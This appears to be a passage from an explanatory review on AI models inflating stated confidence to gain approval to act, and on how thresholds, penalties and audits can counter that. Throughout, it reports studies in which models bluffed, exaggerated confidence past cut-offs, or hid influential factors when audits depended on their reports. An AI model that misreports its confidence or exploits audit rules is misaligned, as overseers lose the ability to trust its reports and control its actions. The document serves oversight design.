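The prompts instructed the model to maximise its fees and described it as a strategic agent whose report need not match the truth. A model that follows instructions would be expected to bluff. The experiment therefore shows that this model can misreport when prompted this way, but not that it would do so in ordinary use, where nobody assigns it that role.

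The prompt's wording also mattered a good deal. With four other versions, the model bluffed on 62% to 86% of hard tasks. These results all come from one model, and the mathematics results come from one set of questions, so the 56% is not an estimate of how often AI systems in general misreport.

A model's confidence can stay informative under incentives when the model gains only by being right and has no separate reward for being believed. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a small pilot study, used this setup by having models bet a fictional currency on their answers. Answers with bets of 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, while those with tiny bets were right much less often.

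### Overconfidence that has nothing to do with a stake

Most overconfidence in language models probably isn't strategic, since it appears even when nothing depends on the confidence they report. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to identify an author's age group. For five of them, stated confidence either didn't help predict whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a stated confidence level mostly indicated which model had given it.

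*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that three models usually reported one of a few high confidence values, whether their answers were right or wrong. Fewer than 5% of reports were below 0.5. Training that rewarded calibration didn't eliminate the pattern, partly because the models rarely reported low confidence, which left the training few low reports to reward. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence to a small set of internal components that respond little to whether the answer is correct. Adjusting only the ten most important components improved calibration considerably.

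A model may also act on confidence without checking whether that confidence is justified. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) tested nine open models on two sets of 1,000 questions. They let each model reason about a question, then added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" to the end of its reasoning. The model could think further before it answered or asked a tool for help.

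In every case, models asked for help more often after the sentence of doubt than after the sentence of confidence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was between 53 and 70 points. But the changes in their decisions had little to do with whether the models needed help. A median of 42% of the changes were right, meaning that a model switched to asking for help on a question it got wrong alone, or to answering one it got right alone. This was only about two points better than changing decisions at random.

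The models could partly identify the questions they would fail. With no inserted sentence, they requested help slightly more often on those questions than on others, by a median of 5.6 points. But when the prompt offered a free expert who was always right, some models still answered between 19% and 96% of questions themselves, even though the expert's help could only have improved their results.

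The study shows that a model can be confident, act on that confidence and be wrong without gaining anything, so an overseer who sees an AI go ahead on cases it should have handed over can't conclude that it was hiding its doubts. The study doesn't show how accurate a model's own expressions of doubt are, because the researchers wrote the sentences.

### Comparing reports with and without the stake

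To separate the two problems, an organisation can ask for the AI's confidence on the same cases twice, once when the report determines whether the AI may act and once when it has no effect and the prompt makes this clear. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) recommends this kind of design, which keeps the tasks the same and varies only the wording of the incentive.

The table shows four invented models, each right on 75% of cases.

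| | Average confidence without the stake | Average confidence with the stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest and well calibrated | 75% | 75% |
| Overconfident but not strategic | 87% | 87% |
| Strategic but otherwise well calibrated | 75% | 82% |
| Overconfident and strategic | 87% | 92% |

The gap between the first column and actual accuracy measures ordinary overconfidence, and the gap between the columns measures how much the stake changes the model's stated confidence. Recalibration may be enough if only the first gap is large. If the second gap is large, the organisation also needs to adjust its approval threshold to allow for exaggeration, audit random cases or stop using stated confidence.

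The model should settle on its answer first, and both requests for confidence should concern that answer. Otherwise, if the stake changes the model's answers, it will look as though the stake changed its reports, as partly happened with the mathematics questions. Each request should start from a fresh copy of the conversation so that the model can't see its other report. The organisation should also repeat the request that has no stake, to find out how much reports vary when nothing has changed.

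If two reports on the same answer typically differ by 0.2, 400 answers give a standard error of about 0.01 for the average change. That is small enough to detect a rise like the one in the Confidence Game, from 0.822 to 0.858. But exaggeration near a threshold may barely change the average. In the example with a threshold of 0.8 and a prize of 0.01, the model exaggerates only when its confidence is between 0.7 and 0.8. If those cases make up a tenth of the total, average reported confidence rises by just 0.005.

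The distribution of reports is more revealing. Without the stake, about 40 of the 400 reports would fall between 0.7 and 0.8. With it, that range would be nearly empty and reports would cluster at 0.8. The organisation can then raise the threshold to 0.9 and repeat the test. If the cluster moves to 0.9, a general preference for round numbers can't explain it.

The prompt should describe the stake as it exists in normal use. If it told the model that it is strategic, the test would measure how well the model plays that part. A longer or more complicated prompt might also change the model's reported confidence by itself. The version without the stake should therefore be about as long and describe a similar procedure in which the report has no effect.

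A clean result doesn't prove that the model is honest. The model may detect the test, though this is less likely if the organisation uses ordinary cases and really does decide some of them without looking at the report. A more serious problem is that training may have made exaggeration a habit. A model rewarded for clearing thresholds over many thousands of cases may report high confidence even when a prompt says that nothing depends on it. Both columns would then be equally inflated, and the model would look overconfident but not strategic.

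A developer can detect this by running the same cases on a version of the model saved before the training that rewarded approval. If accuracy is unchanged but reports just below the threshold have become rare, that training is the likely cause. A customer who has only the finished model can compare its stated confidence with how often its repeated answers agree. The two can differ for reasons other than misreporting, but if the difference is much larger just below the approval threshold than elsewhere, the customer has good reason to suspect the reports.

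## Setting approval thresholds and audits for a model that may misreport

An organisation that finds a model exaggerating to win approval can allow for the exaggeration when it sets the threshold. In the example from the last section, reviewers are right on 80% of the cases in question, so the AI should act only when its chance of being right is at least 0.8. Acting alone is worth 0.01 to the AI on the Brier score scale. With the threshold at 0.8, the AI also reports 0.8 and acts when its actual chance of being right is between 0.7 and 0.8, because the accuracy penalty for the false report is smaller than 0.01.

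### The reserve report

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, raise the threshold until a case at exactly 0.8 gains nothing from exaggeration. If the threshold is r, passing such a case off as r costs (r − 0.8)², and this equals the prize when

- (r − 0.8)² = 0.01, so r = 0.9.

They call this figure the reserve report. With the threshold at 0.9, a case at 0.79 would need an exaggeration of 0.11, which brings a penalty of 0.0121 for a gain of 0.01, so the AI does better to report honestly and leave the case to a reviewer. A case at 0.81 needs an exaggeration of only 0.09, with a penalty of 0.0081, so the AI reports 0.9 and acts. It therefore acts on exactly the cases the organisation wanted, although it misreports those between 0.8 and 0.9. The misreporting does no harm if the number only decides approval, but it would mislead a doctor who also read the number as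 the chance of a correct diagnosis.

The reserve stays correct when the mix of cases changes, because it doesn't depend on how common each kind is. But if the reviewers' accuracy fell to 75%, the threshold should fall to 0.85.

The organisation could approve no reports of 0.85 or below and all reports of 0.9 or above, with the chance of approval rising linearly in between. Lovén and Tarkoma's results imply that this sorts the cases as well as a rule that jumps from never to always approving at 0.9. A slightly gentler slope would do very little damage, because the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall.

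The method fails when approval is worth too much to the AI. The highest possible report is 1, and the penalty for reporting a 0.8 case as 1 is 0.2² = 0.04. If the prize for approval is larger than that, no threshold keeps out all the cases below 0.8. With a prize of 0.09, the AI would report 1 on every case from 0.7 upwards. The organisation could then approve reports of 1 by lottery, 44% of the time. This reduces the expected prize to 0.04 and keeps out the cases below 0.8, but reviewers have to decide more than half of the cases that the AI should have handled.

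A developer can avoid the lottery by giving accuracy more weight in training. Quadrupling that weight would reduce a prize of 0.09 to 0.0225, with a reserve of 0.95. Another option is the logarithmic score, which sets no limit on the penalty for a wrong answer reported as certain, so a reserve always exists. If training caps that penalty, the limit on the prize returns.

### Can anyone measure what approval is worth to a model?

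To calculate the reserve, the designer has to know the scoring rule, the reviewers' accuracy and how heavily the model weights approval relative to accuracy. The last is the hardest to find out. Lovén and Tarkoma acknowledge that it depends on the model's training, which the overseer may not control, and that the reserve is only as good as the estimate of this weight.

A trained network may not have such a value. Lovén and colleagues say that their version of the theory does not literally describe what a model does when it answers, since training can inflate the model's reports without the model doing the calculation it describes. On this view, the 0.01 is a property of the training reward. If a single formula rewarded both accuracy and approval, a developer could find the value in the formula, but training may stop before the model reaches the report that scores highest under it.

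An organisation can still estimate the value the model places on approval by comparing its reports with and without a stake. If the threshold is 0.8 and the model starts to exaggerate on cases where its report without a stake is 0.7, it behaves as if approval were worth 0.01. If exaggeration starts at 0.8 when the threshold is 0.9, the same value fits both results and the reserve is probably usable. If the reports still cluster at 0.8, the theory doesn't describe the model well, and raising the threshold would mostly block cases the AI should handle, at least until further training shifted its reports.

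The organisation can also check outcomes. If the true chances are evenly spread, cases with a true chance between 0.8 and 0.9 that the AI reports as 0.9 should turn out right about 85% of the time. A much lower figure means either that approval is worth more to the model than the organisation assumed or that the model is overconfident even when it has no stake in approval. The reserve doesn't correct ordinary overconfidence, because the theory assumes that the model knows its true chance of being right.

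### Changing what the model gains by acting

The simplest remedy is to give the model the same reward whether it acts alone or hands the case over. Scoring its reports for accuracy is then enough to make honest reporting its best strategy, and the threshold can stay at 0.8. This assumes that the developer has found every reward for acting. Training that rewards completed tasks but not well-judged handovers still rewards the model more for acting.

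If the reward is unavoidable, the developer can penalize the AI by 0.01 each time it acts, much as Boutilier proposed cancelling the forecaster's kickback. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this penalty makes honest reports possible but, when a reserve exists, leads to no better decisions than the reserve. The penalty also requires the same estimate of what approval is worth and is less robust to small errors in it.

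A third approach is to give the AI a stake in the outcome. A scaled-down version of the scheme from Kalai and colleagues adds 0.2 to the AI's score for acting correctly and deducts 0.8 for acting wrongly. An AI that acts on a case where it has a 0.75 chance of being right now loses 0.05 on average, five times the prize.

The table shows, for each design, the lowest chance of being right at which the AI would act. The target is 0.8, and the designer assumes that acting is worth 0.01. The stake in the last column is added to the Brier score and can be set without estimating the prize.

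| What acting is really worth | Threshold of 0.9 | Threshold of 0.8, charge of 0.01 | Threshold of 0.8, stake in the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| 0.008 | 0.811 | 0.845 | 0.792 |
| 0.010 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.790 |
| 0.012 | 0.790 | 0.755 | 0.788 |
| 0.040 | 0.700 | 0.627 | 0.761 |

Small errors in the charge matter because the penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny. If the charge is too low by just 0.002, the AI gains from exaggerating by up to 0.045. At a threshold of 0.9, the AI already has to exaggerate a good deal, so a slightly larger reward makes little difference.

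Giving the AI a stake in the outcome works best over most of this range because the AI then loses money in the same cases as the organisation. But the developer has to know how accurate the reviewers are on this kind of case and find out how the AI's own decisions turned out.

### Taking the estimate from somewhere else

The organisation could also take the estimate from a separate model, as Lovén and colleagues suggest, provided it knows enough about the case. They point out that a noisy estimator can look better than it is. Suppose its estimates are typically off by 0.05 and the true chances in 10,000 cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The noise adds only 0.0025 to its Brier penalty, but about 200 cases with a true chance below the 0.8 threshold get through and about 200 above it don't.

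Most of these cases are close to 0.8, where it hardly matters who decides, so the mistakes add only about 12 errors in total. The mistakes would matter more if some of the AI's errors were far more harmful than a reviewer's.

Systematic errors are more worrying than random ones. Training that still rewards the acting model for approval will favour answers that the estimator overrates, so the model will have an incentive to exaggerate in its answers instead of in its confidence reports. A probe that reads the model's internal activity has the same weakness, because training that rewards a high reading may change the activity without improving the answers. Both methods are safer if the developer keeps the estimate out of the acting model's reward and refits the estimator for each new version of the model.

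Another possibility is to commit to a rule in advance. Lovén and colleagues describe a fixed list of the actions the AI may take in each situation. The AI must hand over anything not on the list, and anything on it for which its honest confidence is below the threshold. Their proof assumes that someone blocks every departure from this policy and that whoever takes over does the task as well as possible.

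An organisation can enforce the list, since it can see what the AI is trying to do. But it can't block a dishonest report, because a single case doesn't reveal whether a model that reported 0.8 confidence was really only 0.75 confident. A workable alternative is to ignore reported confidence and approve whole kinds of case based on their past record. The model then gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence, but it may gain by misdescribing a case as a permitted kind, so something other than the model should sort the cases. The organisation also loses any useful information from differences in the model's confidence within each kind.

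### Why audits should not depend on the report

Rewarding accuracy requires checking whether the AI was right, and few organisations can do that for every case. Suppose auditors check a random 10% of cases and the developer scores the AI's accuracy only on those. The expected accuracy penalty falls to a tenth, but the AI still receives the prize every time it acts. Relative to accuracy, acting is now worth 0.1, which is too much for any threshold to work. At a threshold of 0.9, the AI would act on cases down to about 0.58. The developer can correct this by multiplying each audited penalty by ten.

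The AI also has a reason to misreport when its report affects the chance of an audit. An organisation might score every case that goes to a reviewer, because someone is looking at it anyway, but only 10% of those the AI decides. Suppose the AI has a 75% chance of being right. An honest report of 0.75 sends the case to a reviewer and has an expected penalty of 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. A report of 0.9 lets the AI decide. Its expected penalty would be 0.21 if it were always scored, but is only about 0.02 with a 10% chance of an audit. The AI therefore gains by exaggerating even if acting is worth nothing to it. It would gain by reporting 0.9 even on a case that it had only a 10% chance of getting right.

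To avoid this, the organisation can score the same random share of cases above and below the threshold. If it wants to audit some reports more often, it can divide each penalty by the case's chance of being audited, so that the expected penalty doesn't depend on that chance.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, asked models to rate how much each part of a question had influenced their answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. To audit a claim, the researchers changed that part of the question three times and counted how often the answer changed. Three trials give only a rough estimate, so a model can be penalized even for an honest claim. If auditors mostly check the parts that a model calls important, the model can escape all penalties by calling everything unimportant.

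The researchers used data from 4,000 records to calculate the most profitable reports for a simulated agent. When the chance of an audit rose in proportion to the importance the agent claimed for a factor, it reported 36.9% of the factors as zero when they did matter and the other 63.1% truthfully. But the truthful reports appear to cover only factors that had no influence, for which zero is the right answer, so the agent seems to have hidden every factor that mattered. Adding a bonus for each factor reported made it exaggerate 63.1% of the factors instead.

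All of the agent's reports were truthful when the chance of an audit didn't depend on what it reported. About 98% were truthful when only a tenth of the audits ignored the report, with the total number of audits unchanged. The proof for this mixed rule compares honesty only with hiding everything, so the evidence that the rule also prevents partial distortion comes from the simulation.

Zhang and colleagues then told five commercial models to earn as much as they could and had them choose from a list of possible reports. When the list showed the expected reward for each report, the models overwhelmingly hid the factors under the proportional rule and told the truth under the fixed one. When the models had only a description of the audit rule, they adapted to it much less.

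### Audited scoring for groups of agents

Agents compete for approval when each states its confidence and a platform uses only the most confident one. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a payment scheme for this setting called audited pivot scoring. The scheme subtracts the value of being chosen and scores every agent, chosen or not, for accuracy on randomly audited cases. It also credits a chosen agent when an audit finds its work useful and charges it for displacing others.

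Suppose there is one place, and agent B has reported 0.7. Agent A believes its own work has a 0.6 chance of being useful. If A reports 0.71 to take the place, it can expect a credit of 0.6 and a charge of 0.7, for a loss of 0.1, plus an accuracy penalty of about 0.01. Without the credit and the charge, only the 0.01 penalty would discourage it from exaggerating. This resembles the stake in the outcome described above, with a rival agent instead of the human reviewer.

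The researchers tested the incentives on 200 web-search queries. Six agents built on three models each stated how likely their material was to be relevant, and the platform chose two. The researchers compared each agent's report with the confidence it had stated before it learned of any payment. The last column of the table counts agents whose earlier stated confidence was too low for them to be chosen.

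| What the agent earned | Saw the expected payoffs | Average change in report | Raised report past the cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (asked again) | No | 0.185 | 0% |
| Benefit of being chosen | No | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Benefit plus accuracy score | No | 0.225 | 51.6% |
| Benefit plus accuracy score | Yes | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| Accuracy score, benefit cancelled | Yes | 0.007 | 2.1% |
| Audited pivot scoring | Yes | 0.014 | 0.8% |

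In the third and fourth rows, being chosen was worth 1, as much as the largest possible accuracy penalty. An agent that cared only about its payoff would have crossed the cut-off almost every time. The models did so about half the time when they had to work this out for themselves, and three-quarters of the time when they could see the payoffs. A designer inferring the value of approval from this behaviour would get two different estimates, even though the value was the same.

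The full scheme wasn't clearly better than the simpler one, which only cancelled the benefit and scored accuracy. The agents chosen were the same as those chosen from their earlier reports for 85.5% of queries under the full scheme and 92.5% under the simpler one. The full scheme's advantages appeared mainly in simulations with imperfect agents or designers. When the researchers added noise to the simulated agents' payoff calculations, misreporting changed the platform's choice of agents in 11.2% of cases under the full scheme and 18.6% under the simpler one.

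When the designer's figure for the benefit was wrong by 5%, the share of queries with the right choice of agents fell from 100% to 46.5% under the full scheme and to about 15% under the simpler one. With a 10% chance of an audit, the variance of the payments was 15 times as high as with full auditing, and in more than half of the rounds no agent was audited. In training, such erratic payments would probably make the incentive harder to learn.

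In both studies, the models responded to incentives far more when the researchers spelled them out. This is mildly reassuring about current models, which don't exploit every opening that theory predicts. But it also means a well-designed payment scheme may not produce honest reports if the model doesn't understand it. Zhou and colleagues tested their two honest schemes only on models that could see the payoffs. Neither study trained a model under its payment rule, so neither shows how training would change the reports.

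### When the auditor is weaker than the model

So far, we have assumed that the auditor knows whether the AI was right. If the AI is better at the task than anyone available to check it, an audit shows only whether the auditor agrees with it.

Suppose an auditor judges 80% of the AI's answers correctly, whether those answers are right or wrong. An answer with a 95% chance of being right passes the audit 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77% of the time, so an AI whose accuracy is scored by these audits does best to report 0.77. The organisation can recover the original probability if it knows how accurate the auditor is, but the auditor's errors also bring the reports closer together. A case at 0.8 passes 68% of the time and one at 0.7 passes 62% of the time, so reporting the weaker case as the stronger lowers the AI's expected score by only 0.06² = 0.0036, compared with 0.01 with a perfect auditor.

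No such conversion works when the auditor's mistakes depend on how persuasive the answer is. If an auditor accepts 90% of a certain kind of plausible but wrong answer, the AI's best report on such an answer is 0.9, even if it knows the answer is wrong. More audits by the same person would only reinforce the incentive to report 0.9.

The organisation should base its scores, as far as possible, on outcomes that can be checked without the auditor's expertise. Later events settle some of these, such as whether a storm came ashore where the AI predicted. A computer can check others, such as whether a formal proof is valid. The organisation can also include cases whose answers it already knows, though this works only if the model can't tell them from ordinary ones.

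The audits by Zhang and colleagues suggest another option that doesn't require anyone to grade the models' answers. The auditor changed part of the question, ran the model again and compared the two answers. This can expose a false claim about what influenced an answer, but it can't show that the answer was right, because a model that makes the same mistake every time would pass.

Even the claims about influence can be hard to judge this way. In one of the study's questions, John did well on the mathematics part of an interview and Helen did badly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro said that John was good at mathematics and that gender had played no part in its answer, but changing the candidates' identities changed the answer. But if the change swapped the two people, the right answer would have changed too. Changing one part at a time can also miss an influence. If either of two documents is enough to support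 an answer, removing just one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant.

These checks don't cover many of the answers where people would most like to rely on a stronger AI, such as advice whose effects take years to appear or a research judgement that nobody else can assess. A model that reports honestly when its answers can be checked may also do so when they can't, but the rewards give it no reason to, especially if it can tell which answers are checkable. When answers can't be checked, the organisation should not use the AI's stated confidence to decide whether it may act. It can limit the AI to reversible steps, or have it gather evidence that a weaker judge can verify.
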